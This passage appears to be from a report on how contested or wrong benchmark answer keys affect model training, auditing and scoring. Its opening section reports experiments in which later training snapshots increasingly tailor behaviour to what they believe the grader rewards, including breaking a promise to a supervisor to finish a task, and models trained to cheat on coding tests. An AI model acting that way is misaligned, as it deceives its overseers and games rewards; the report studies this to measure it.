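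The researchers trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers about what different parties prefer. In the first copy's documents, the grader favours double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership favours single ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then writes more double quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The documents never describe how a model behaves, so they give the model no example to imitate.

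Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots favored the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

The effect was larger in a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and leadership wants honesty, and 9 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants finished tasks. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Before reading any of the documents, the late snapshot already broke the promise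 about 87 per cent of the time, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

The method also identified models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 33 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, none of which involved science questions or answer keys. Also, nobody had corrupted the o3 rewards to produce the effect. The results do make one part of the argument more plausible. A model that acts on what it expects the grader to reward would give the textbook answer to a disputed question because that is the most likely key. This model would be closer to the model that only reports the consensus than to the one that believes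 it.

The same method could test this directly. One copy of a model would read documents saying that science graders reward the textbook answer and researchers want a fair account of the evidence, and another would read the reverse. If the two copies' answers to open questions differed much more late in training than early on, the model would have learned to tailor its scientific answers to what it believes the grader rewards.

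### An experiment on contested keys

None of these experiments isolates the effect of contested keys. In mathematics and database queries, a key is usually right or wrong, and Zhu and Kang name their focus on such tasks as a main limitation of their study. Yang et al. and Damani et al. test their models on GPQA, but a GPQA score measures only how often answers match the key. It can't show whether a model presents a disputed claim as settled, or whether training made it do so more often.

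A decisive experiment would train copies of the same model in the same way on different keys:

| Training run | Settled items | Contested items | Key for the contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled only | 10,000 | 0 | None |
| Majority key | 9,000 | 1,000 | The majority view |
| Random side | 9,000 | 1,000 | One of the two main views, chosen by coin flip |
| Open | 9,000 | 1,000 | "Unsettled" |

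The test would use disputes from fields that did not appear in training. If the training set asked whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first, for example, the test would contain nothing about early animals. People on both sides of each dispute would first have to agree that the question is clear and that the evidence leaves it open. Specialists who did not know which model had written a response would judge whether it presented one side as settled. Each question would appear once as an exam item and once as an ordinary request for an explanation, to show whether a model does this only in exams.

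The test also needs settled questions from the same fields. Without them, a model that called every question unsettled would score very well, and the training run with "unsettled" as a key might well produce such a model.

If the majority-key model presents more disputes as settled than both the settled-only and random-side models, one-sided keys are the cause. If all three trained models do this equally often, and more often than the untrained model, the cause is more likely to be the binary reward itself. That would support the version of the argument that needs hardly any contested items. If the trained models do this no more often than the untrained model, the argument fails for the model and amount of training tested.

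The differences may be modest, so the test has to be fairly large. Suppose the settled-only model presents 30 per cent of new disputes as settled and the majority-key model 40 per cent. About 350 test disputes would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Researchers should repeat each run several times, because reinforcement learning results vary. They should also use at least two model families, given what happened with Qwen, and try a training set with fewer than 10 per cent contested items. Most estimates for real benchmarks are several times lower than that, and an effect at 10 per cent might disappear at 1 per cent.

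Training would probably cost less than the expert labor. Zhu and Kang ran their smaller models on four A100 graphics processors, which many university groups have. If four specialists each spent half an hour on each of 1,350 disputes, the panels would cost about $270,000 at GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour. Judging the responses would cost extra.

New evidence will eventually settle some of the disputed test questions. If the researchers published the models' answers and confidence before then, they could later check how each model did on the questions where the majority turned out to be wrong.

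## Correcting keys by asking other models

Expert reviewers are expensive, so auditors increasingly use AI models to decide which items to check first, as Alibaba's team did with Humanity's Last Exam. This works well when the key contains one person's careless error, because many models will give a different answer. It is riskier when the key contradicts the textbooks, because models trained on those textbooks will give the textbook answer whether or not the key is right.

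### How a pattern of answers exposes a bad key

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, adapted an old technique from exam design. For each of nine benchmarks, they first built a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, entering 1 where the model's answer matched the key and 0 where it did not. Each table covered between 40 and 91 models, using results from HELM, a public leaderboard.

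The method rests on an assumption that most benchmark users already make. A single average score is a fair summary of a model only if all the items measure roughly the same ability. Truong and colleagues show that if the total score captures everything the table reveals about a model's ability, the chance of a match follows a formula called the Rasch model:

chance of a match = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

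A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty matches the key 73 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a model one unit below. More able models should therefore do better on every item, and each item should correlate positively with the total score. A wrong key is one possible reason for a negative correlation.

The table below shows invented results for six models on six items. The last item is the dichlorobutane question with the wrong key, 4. The three models that do best on the other items count correctly and answer 3, while the other three use the rule of thumb and answer 4.

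| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Dichlorobutane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation with total | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.71 | |

The models that matched the dichlorobutane key have an average total of 3, and those that missed it have an average of 4.33. To get the correlation, we divide the difference by the standard deviation of the totals (0.94) and multiply by 0.5, a factor that depends on how many models matched:

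(3 − 4.33) ÷ 0.94 × 0.5 = −0.71

Correcting the key to 3 swaps the zeros and ones in that column and changes the correlation to +0.93. Model D, which was tied with B and C, falls two points behind them.

Besides this item–total correlation, Truong and colleagues use two statistics that compare each item with all the others. One is the average tetrachoric correlation, which treats each 0 or 1 as showing whether a hidden continuous quantity passed a threshold. The other is a scalability coefficient, which compares an item's associations with the other items to those expected by chance. Each statistic missed some faulty items that another caught.

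A flagged item can also be sound. If a benchmark tests several skills, an item that depends on an unusual skill can correlate negatively with the other items.

### From a flag to a verdict

For each benchmark, Truong and colleagues ranked the items by average tetrachoric correlation and had a reviewer check the 50 most suspicious. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed the mathematics questions. For five MMLU subjects, including chemistry and abstract algebra, the team relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

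In the best result across the nine benchmarks, 42 of the 50 flagged items had real faults, a precision of 84 per cent. Random checking would find far fewer faults. In GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, an earlier audit had marked 88 of 997 items as faulty, so 50 random items would include four or five of them. The new review also found 16 faulty GSM8K items that the earlier audit had missed.

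Precision does not measure how many faulty items went unflagged. Reviewers who see only flagged items may also be more inclined to find errors than reviewers who see a mix of flagged and unflagged items.

The reviewers sorted faults into ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading errors. Some faults were blatant, such as an MMLU question keyed to the answer that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. But the scheme has no category for contested questions. In MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, some options on drugs and infections were so close that experts had to debate best practice to choose between them. A few of those questions may be contested, and a reviewer using this scheme would have to call them ambiguous or leave them unflagged.

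To save the experts' time, Truong and colleagues also tried having a model judge the items first. The judge receives the question, the key and several models' responses. It labels the item valid or invalid, identifies the type of fault and writes a short justification, which an expert then checks. They tested OpenAI's o1 as the judge on the first 100 GSM8K items. People had found 30 of these items faulty, 28 of them because of grading errors, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00".

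The reported precision of 98 per cent can't be literally right. With only 30 faulty items to find, even one false alarm would lower precision from 100 per cent to at most 30 in 31, or 97 per cent. The figure may instead mean that o1 classified 98 of the 100 items correctly. Only one of the 30 faulty items had a wrong key, so the test is hardly evidence that a model can judge disputed science.

### Items that almost every model misses

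A correlation test can miss the most suspicious items, those where all the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. If all six models in the invented table had answered 3, the dichlorobutane column would contain only zeros, and its correlation with any other column would be undefined.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* tabulates 71 models' results on 13,868 MMLU questions. None of the models matched the key on a law question about a candidate who could not collect enough signatures to get on the ballot. The key is D, but five of the six answers displayed are B. If the models had guessed independently among four options, the chance that none would match the key is less than one in 700 million. Either the key is wrong or a plausible wrong option misled the models, and counting their answers can't show which.

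Counting how many models answer each question correctly can help reviewers find wrong keys. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and reviewed every question that at most one model answered correctly. They checked the original exam materials and found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam from Arkansas. One key said that a study allowed no inference, when it allowed inference to a population, and the other listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on images or needed a result from an earlier question that the models had not seen.

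The threshold for review is strict. If each of the 15 models had an independent 10 per cent chance of matching a wrong key by luck, two or more would match it 45 per cent of the time, and the item would not be reviewed.

A review that starts from the models' failures also tends to raise their scores. McGee and colleagues' two corrections raise a model's score by up to 2.7 percentage points. Their review would have missed a wrong key that most of the models matched, and those models would have kept the credit.

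### Two reviews in mathematics

This kind of review has been most productive in mathematics. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions in spring 2026, mostly at a workshop. A contributor could submit a question only if no more than three of five leading models matched the contributor's answer. As with HLE, this rule favours wrong keys as well as hard questions. Contributors then had to write out a full solution, and several found their own mistakes in doing so.

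The audit had three stages. First, all contributors could see one another's questions alongside the models' answers, which exposed some minor and major errors. Next, a language model reviewed every submission and flagged 16 possible problems with the mathematics. The organisers raised these with the authors, who made 12 mostly minor revisions, and three questions were dropped. Finally, the authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved.

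During later testing, authors corrected four more answers. Three changed to the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given, which added at most three points to the model's final score of 88. The fourth changed to a different answer, but the model's disagreement with the original key was still useful.

Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath was larger. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the benchmark's several hundred unpublished problems, which range from undergraduate to research level. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of problems and assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious. Errors were then being found a few at a time. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, staff found faults in two problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro and gave several models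 credit for answers that the benchmark had marked wrong.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed after a human review, leaving 338. In total, 147 of the 350 problems were faulty, or 42 per cent, four times the error rate cautiously assumed eight months earlier.

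A third of 350 is about 117, so about 30 of the faulty problems must have been found after the May notice. The human reviewers probably did more than approve the model's list, although they may have had further help from models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All the models' scores rose after the corrections, but their ranking changed little.

Epoch AI did not name the reviewing model in its notice. The choice matters because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, has the solutions to most of the problems. A model trained on those solutions would probably repeat the wrong keys instead of challenging them. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores show little sign of such training. In Tiers 1–3, it solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 per cent of the rest. In Tier 4, it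 solved 25 and 55 per cent, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These reviews are good evidence that models can find mistakes in mathematics, where a reader can check a proposed correction line by line, whether it came from a model or a professor. Checking a claim about what causes a disease is different, because the reviewer has to consult studies that neither the key nor the model's answer contains.

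### What agreement between models is worth

When 50 models reject a key, their agreement is weaker evidence against it than 50 independent votes would be, because their mistakes are not independent. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that wrong answers were systematically correlated across models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. With three wrong options per question, models choosing among them at random would agree 33 per cent of the time. The researchers found substantial agreement overall, and 97 per cent for two closely related Llama models. In the largest dataset, with 349 models, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong.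 This is a problem for auditors, who naturally pick the most accurate models as judges.

Wrong keys could produce some of that last effect, because two accurate models that both give the true answer to a wrongly keyed question count as making the same error. But about 1.4 per cent of MMLU's keys are wrong, and the best model in Stanford AIMS Lab's table misses 12.4 per cent of the questions, so wrong keys can explain only about a ninth of its misses.

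Models from different companies also tend to miss the same questions. In the September 2026 run of the Leipzig questions, GPT-6 Astra missed nine and Claude Opus 5.5 missed 15. If their failures were independent, they would have had one or two in common, but Stump and colleagues' figures imply five. Some of this overlap arises because certain questions are hard for everyone, which is less worrying than different models giving the same wrong answer.

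A study cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) has the title "Nine judges, two effective votes". The usual formula for averaging correlated measurements shows how nine can shrink to two:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 2.0. With 71 judges it is only 2.2, because each new judge mostly repeats the others.

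Truong and colleagues found that precision rose with the number and variety of models, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The statistics study used only 15 models from four companies. Variety helps most against errors specific to one developer's training, and much less against mistakes in textbooks, since all ten organisations probably trained on them.

### When a correction installs the consensus

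A question in a hypothetical 1989 medical benchmark asks for the main cause of duodenal ulcers. The question's author has read Marshall and Warren's biopsy study and the 1988 trial, and marks "bacterial infection" as the correct answer. The models, trained on textbooks of the time, all answer "excess acid".

An auditor who counts how many responses match the key will flag the item. A judging model that is shown the key beside responses that all say acid will probably judge the key wrong. If the reviewer then checks a standard textbook, it will support the models' answer, and the reviewer will change the key to "excess acid". A model that gave the correct answer, based on the trial, would then be marked wrong.

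The models' unanimity should have been given almost no weight here. Suppose models trained on the same textbooks all give the textbook answer 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 90 per cent when it is wrong. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, whereas agreement among the five independent experts in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 1,024.

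Correlation statistics might do somewhat better than a simple count. If only the strongest models had matched "bacterial infection", the item would have correlated positively with the total score and looked like a hard question with a correct key. But if the total score mostly measured textbook knowledge, the models that matched might well have been low scorers, and the item would have looked faulty.

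Even so, a benchmark's maintainers could reasonably accept this risk. Suppose that among 1,000 items, 50 keys have one-off mistakes, ten repeat a misconception that also appears in the models' answers, and five are right where the textbooks are wrong. The models' answers differ from the first 50 keys and the last five. If reviewers always adopt the models' answers, they correct 50 keys and make five correct ones wrong, so the number of wrong keys falls from 60 to 15.

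Reducing the number of wrong keys from 60 to 15 is a large improvement for anyone who wants to rank models, but it is less reassuring for anyone who trains on similar keys. Only ten of the 60 wrong keys favoured the textbook misconception before the review, whereas all 15 do now. The errors were mostly random and are now entirely systematic, which means a model can learn them. Repeating the review would not reveal any of them, because the models' answers now match all 15 wrong keys.

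### Keeping the decision with the expert

The natural reply is that a flag only marks a key for an expert to check, and the expert can still decide to keep it. The fourth Leipzig correction supports this, since its author accepted neither the original answer nor the model's. Whether the reply holds in general depends on how the expert works.

An expert who checks a flagged key against a textbook or a model's summary is relying on the same source as the models' answer. Checking the primary literature tests the key more fairly. In the 1989 example, a reviewer who read the biopsy study and the trial would have seen that there was a serious alternative to the textbook view, and that the key's author had evidence for it.

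The expert should also answer the question alone, with reasons and sources, before seeing any verdict, because a fluent argument from the models is easy to accept, especially at the end of a long list. The organisers can then show the original key and the models' answer side by side without revealing which is which. In the judging pass in *Fantastic Bugs*, by contrast, the expert starts from the model's justification. This saves time and works well for spotting that "$7.00" equals "$7", but it makes it harder to tell whether the expert would have reached the same conclusion alone. The Leipzig authors also saw the models' answers before revising their own.

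These precautions would protect the five minority keys in the example but would do nothing about the ten shared misconceptions, which nobody flags. To find those, reviewers have to check some items where the models' answers match the key. In a random sample of 100 of the 945 unflagged items, they should expect to find about one. Sampling is too slow for cleaning up a benchmark, but it gives an estimate of how many errors remain among the unflagged items. Mixing the sampled items with the flagged ones also keeps reviewers from knowing which were flagged.

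Finally, the expert needs to be able to leave an item unresolved. If the expert can only keep or replace the key, a contested question will still get a single answer, and the models' agreement may decide which one. Alibaba's team had an "uncertain" category for HLE. A careful reviewer in 1989 might have put the ulcer question in a similar category, with citations for both sides, so that later reviewers could return to it when new trials appeared.

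## Scoring questions that have no agreed answer

When a reviewer marks an item as unresolved, the benchmark's maintainers still have to decide how to score it. They can drop it, change what counts as a correct response, or ask models for something other than a single answer. The choice matters most if developers use the same scoring as a training reward. A useful test case is the earlier example in which the evidence favours A over B by 60 to 40, but 80 per cent of key-writers choose A.

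### Removing items and accepting several answers

Removing disputed items is the simplest option, but it assumes that auditors can find them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge whose questions are generated by an AI agent, which rewords ambiguous questions if it can and drops the rest. For example, the agent added the court and the year to "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" but dropped a question about how much copper a mine would produce at a given price.

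If disputed items are removed, a developer who takes part in the audit can raise its own model's score by objecting only to items the model misses. Honest objections also remove some hard but sound items, because experts sometimes get those wrong. Training on the remaining items doesn't correct a model's tendency to always commit to one answer, because none of them are open questions.

Accepting several answers works well for ambiguous items. If chemists and engineers use opposite signs for the work done by a gas, a grader can accept either sign. On a contested question, such as whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first, accepting both answers stops the grader from marking down an informed minority. But it also gives a model that guesses at random between the two the same score as one that has weighed the genetic evidence. Splitting the credit by the strength of the evidence, say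 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, doesn't help much either. A model that answers A with probability p then scores 0.4 + 0.2p on average, so it does best by always answering A.

A model could also get the mark by naming every candidate. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions address this with an example question about who devised a well-known thought experiment in philosophy, where the answer key is Carl Ginet. A response counts as no answer if it combines an admission of ignorance with the suggestion "Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet", even though it contains the right name.

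### "Unsettled" as an answer

Maintainers could instead store "unsettled" as the correct answer. Of the changes that keep a single stored answer, only this one directly rewards a model for recognising an open question. Specialists on both sides would have to agree that the evidence leaves the matter open, which is a stronger condition than failing to verify an answer. Many items in HLE-Verified's uncertain set would not meet that condition without further review.

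A model can game this key by calling every difficult question "unsettled". If it assigns a 30 per cent chance to its best answer matching the key and a 35 per cent chance to the key being "unsettled", it will choose "unsettled", even if the question has a well-known answer that the model never learned. Giving a small amount of credit for a separate "I don't know" response would reduce this incentive.

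A better safeguard is to mix in settled questions that sound controversial, such as whether HIV causes AIDS, and report results for settled and disputed questions separately.

The label also doesn't show how strongly the evidence favours an answer. A question on which the evidence favours A by 55 to 45 gets the same label as one where it favours A by 80 to 20, although a doctor choosing a treatment would want to know which it was.

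### Dated and delayed keys

Adding a date to an answer key changes the question from what is true to what the evidence supported at that time. AA-Omniscience already records an estimate of when the answer to each question first became public. For scientific keys, the date when someone last checked the evidence would be more useful. Models are scored against the answer accepted on the key's date, so a model that correctly anticipates a change is marked wrong until the maintainers update the key.

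Revising answer keys helps, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of its AA-Omniscience benchmark, which revised ambiguous or erroneous questions and removed the easiest ones. Most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. HLE-Rolling's scores are hard to compare over time for a similar reason. Developers can also game revisions by pressing for changes that suit their models, but maintainers can make this harder by publishing a reason for every change.

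For a contested question, maintainers could leave the key blank, store each model's answer and stated confidence, and score them when new evidence arrives. If the 60:40 estimate is sound, A will turn out to be right 60 per cent of the time on questions of this kind. Under the Brier-term reward described earlier, answering A with 60 per cent confidence would score 0.36 on average, compared with 0.32 at 80 per cent and 0.20 at 100 per cent. Scoring against the key-writers' choices favoured reporting 80 per cent.

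A delayed key is the most direct of these schemes for testing whether an answer is true, but it is slow. A model's answer to the ulcer question in 1980 could not have been scored for more than a decade. Old disputes can't be used instead, because today's models were trained on text that reveals how they ended. Disputes that are settled quickly may also differ from those that last.

### When answering pays

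Giving credit for abstaining is the most developed alternative. Suppose a response that matches the key earns 1 point, a response that doesn't costs c points, and no answer earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of matching earns

p − (1 − p)c

on average. This is more than zero only if p(1 + c) > c, so the model should answer only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. A penalty of 1 point raises it to 50 per cent, 3 points to 75 per cent and 9 points to 90 per cent. A model can calculate the threshold only if it is given the penalty, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question.

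The expected score still depends on the probability of matching the key. In the 60:40 example, A matches 80 per cent of the time, so answering A raises the expected score as long as the penalty is below 4 points. A model that went by the evidence alone would stop answering at 1.5 points. Between those two penalties, the scheme rewards an answer that the evidence doesn't justify.

A penalty for wrong answers also increases the loss from disagreeing with a mistaken consensus. With a penalty of 1 point, a candidate who blamed infection for ulcers in 1980 would have scored −1 instead of 0, while one who left the question blank would have scored 0. Abstention credit therefore helps candidates who doubt the key, but not those who answer against it on good evidence.

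AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would score 0. Only three of the 36 models they tested in 2025 scored above zero, so such a model would have ranked fourth. Even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42 per cent of the questions. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to a third.

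### How much current models guess

The best models now score well above zero on AA-Omniscience, so refusing every question, which scores zero, is no longer a good strategy. These models still differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and the instructions to models state that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

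The table combines results from two Artificial Analysis sources, the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The numbers of wrong answers, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
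| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 |

OpenAI's models guess at rates closer to those of Anthropic's models than of Google's. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50 per cent in October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Earlier OpenAI models guessed more often. On the previous set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92 to 51 per cent when GPT-6 Astra came out.

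Penalizing wrong answers changes the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by about 7 points on accuracy alone, but trails it by 6 when each wrong answer loses a point. Claude Fable 5.2 has a large enough lead in correct answers to stay ahead of Carbon until the penalty reaches about 3 points. A hospital and a quiz team could reasonably choose different models, because a wrong answer can do more harm in a hospital.

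Reporting a hallucination rate separately can also penalize a model for knowing more, which the net score does not do. Artificial Analysis's overall index weights accuracy at 10 per cent and the absence of hallucination at 5 per cent. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers and declines or partly answers about 9. If it learned the answer to one question it now declines, its hallucination rate would rise from 12 in 21 to 12 in 20. The index would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination, so the model's overall score would fall slightly.

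These results show that a model can be good at declining questions it can't answer and still have competitive knowledge. They don't show whether a model can recognise a contested question, because AA-Omniscience's questions are meant to have exactly one answer.

### Scoring against the spread of expert opinion

Maintainers could also survey specialists and ask each model how opinion divides. If 80 of 100 specialists choose A, a simple score is

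1 − (stated share − 0.8)².

A model that gives 80 per cent earns 1.00, and one that gives 60 or 100 per cent earns 0.96. This reflects opinion more fairly than a single key, since it credits the model for accounting for the minority view. But a model can get full marks by predicting how specialists' opinions are divided, without being able to judge the evidence. The organisers can also influence the result by choosing which specialists to survey, and even a fairly chosen sample of 20 has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

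Asking the specialists for probabilities instead of votes would bring the scoring target closer to the evidence. If every specialist gave answer A a 60 per cent chance of being right, all of them would vote for A, and the vote would be unanimous even though the question was nearly even. The average of their probabilities would be 60 per cent. That average would be wrong only if the specialists had misjudged the evidence in the same direction, and a survey can't detect a shared error of that kind.

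A benchmark could therefore ask a model what share of specialists would choose A and how likely A is to be true. In the running example, the best answers are 80 and 60 per cent. The maintainers could score the first answer immediately and the second when new evidence arrives. A model that gives different answers for good reasons can at least distinguish the consensus from the evidence.

Artificial Analysis already scores confidence against ordinary keys. The Decision Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in November gives each response

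50 × (1 + match − (confidence − match)²),

which is the earlier reward with a Brier term, moved to a scale from 0 to 100. On one test of reading documents, a model called Clef got 36 per cent of the documents fully right and Celeris-1.1 Decision only 24 per cent, but their scores were equal because Celeris was better calibrated. On a contested question, this formula would still reward a model for predicting the key-writers.

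### Cultural consensus theory

Some methods infer the answers from a group's responses instead of using a key. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced one for anthropologists, who often know neither the right answers about a culture nor which informants know them. *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) worked out the mathematics for yes-or-no questions.

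The model assumes that every question has one answer that holds for the whole group, that people's errors are independent, and that all the questions are equally difficult. Each person has a competence D, the probability of knowing the answer, and guesses otherwise. If guesses are evenly split between yes and no, two people will give the same answer with probability

(1 + D₁D₂) ÷ 2.

How often two people's answers match therefore gives the product of their competences, and the match rates among three people are enough to calculate each person's competence. Suppose Ann and Ben match on 86 per cent of questions, Ann and Cat on 72.5 per cent, and Ben and Cat on 70 per cent. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives products of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Ann's competence squared is then 0.72 × 0.45 ÷ 0.40 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben's is 0.8 and Cat's is 0.5.

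To infer the answer to a question, the method adds up weighted votes. Each person's weight is

ln((1 + D) ÷ (1 − D)),

the logarithm of the odds that they are right. The weights are about 2.9 for Ann, 2.2 for Ben and 1.1 for Cat. If Ann says yes and the others say no, the inferred answer is no, by 3.3 to 2.9.

This makes sense for questions such as which illnesses a community regards as contagious, because the anthropologist wants to know what its members believe in common. On a scientific question, the group can share a mistake. If ten specialists each have a competence of 0.8 and eight choose A, the method gives odds of 9⁶ to 1 in favor of A, or more than 500,000 to 1. The evidence in the running example supports odds of only 1.5 to 1. The method overstates the odds because it treats specialists who learned from the same papers as independent.

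Batchelder and Romney offer a partial check on whether a group shares one set of answers. If it does, a single underlying factor should explain most of the agreement among its members. A strong second factor suggests that there may be two schools of thought, which would be a useful sign of contested questions. But one disputed item among a hundred settled ones would hardly change the result.

*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) cites Weller's finding that the competence estimates can vary substantially even when everyone is equally competent. People who coordinate their answers would also raise one another's estimated competence, so panel members with an interest in the outcome could easily manipulate the method.

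### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for both an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method uses these predictions, which ordinary votes don't collect, to select the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no usually know about Harrisburg and realise that many people don't, so they expect to be in the minority.

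Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and that 60 per cent would say yes if it were not and 90 per cent if it were. People know these rates but not which case is real, so they predict a yes vote of between 60 and 90 per cent. If the average prediction is 80 per cent and the actual yes vote is 60 per cent, the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular, because it gets 40 per cent of the vote when people expected 20.

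Prelec and colleagues also show why asking people how sure they are isn't enough. They construct two questions with different correct answers on which ideal respondents give the same votes with the same confidence. The average predictions in the table follow from their figures.

| Question | Vote for yes | Confidence of yes voters | Confidence of no voters | Average predicted vote for yes | Surprisingly popular answer |
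|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | 67% | 67% | 83% | 81% | No |
| Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? | 67% | 67% | 83% | 42% | Yes |

The method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions for dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions provided little information. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, the method made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

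The art results show how an informed group can judge poorly. Each art professional knew that most works are cheap and took this into account. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25 per cent.

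The method could sometimes recover a correct minority view in science. Suppose that in 1989, 80 per cent of gastroenterologists blamed acid for ulcers and expected 95 per cent of their colleagues to agree, while the 20 per cent who blamed infection expected 85 per cent to choose acid. The average prediction for acid would be 93 per cent, above the actual 80, so "infection" would be the surprisingly popular answer.

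The method would have been much less useful in 1980, because hardly anyone had evidence for infection yet. Prelec and colleagues say the method can be no better than its respondents' information. It depends on some respondents having information that others lack, so it would do little for a panel of AI models trained on the same textbooks.

Near-unanimity is also a problem, because small errors in prediction can then reverse the result. If 98 per cent of virologists say that HIV causes AIDS, but on average they predict that 99 per cent will say so, the surprisingly popular answer is that it doesn't. Real respondents could make this error, although ideal ones would not. People can also cheat by underestimating the vote for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a payment rule that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

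### What each scheme rewards

The table applies the schemes to the running example. Numbers in brackets are average rewards.

| Scheme | Best response, or inferred answer | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Single key | A, every time (0.80) | Key-writers' opinion |
| Item removed | None | Truth, on the remaining items |
| A and B both accepted | Either one (1.00) | A fairer picture of opinion |
| "Unsettled" as the key | "Unsettled" (1.00) | Truth about the state of the evidence |
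| Dated key | A, until someone revises the key (0.80) | Truth, after a delay |
| Abstention credit, 1-point penalty | A (0.60) | Key-writers' opinion |
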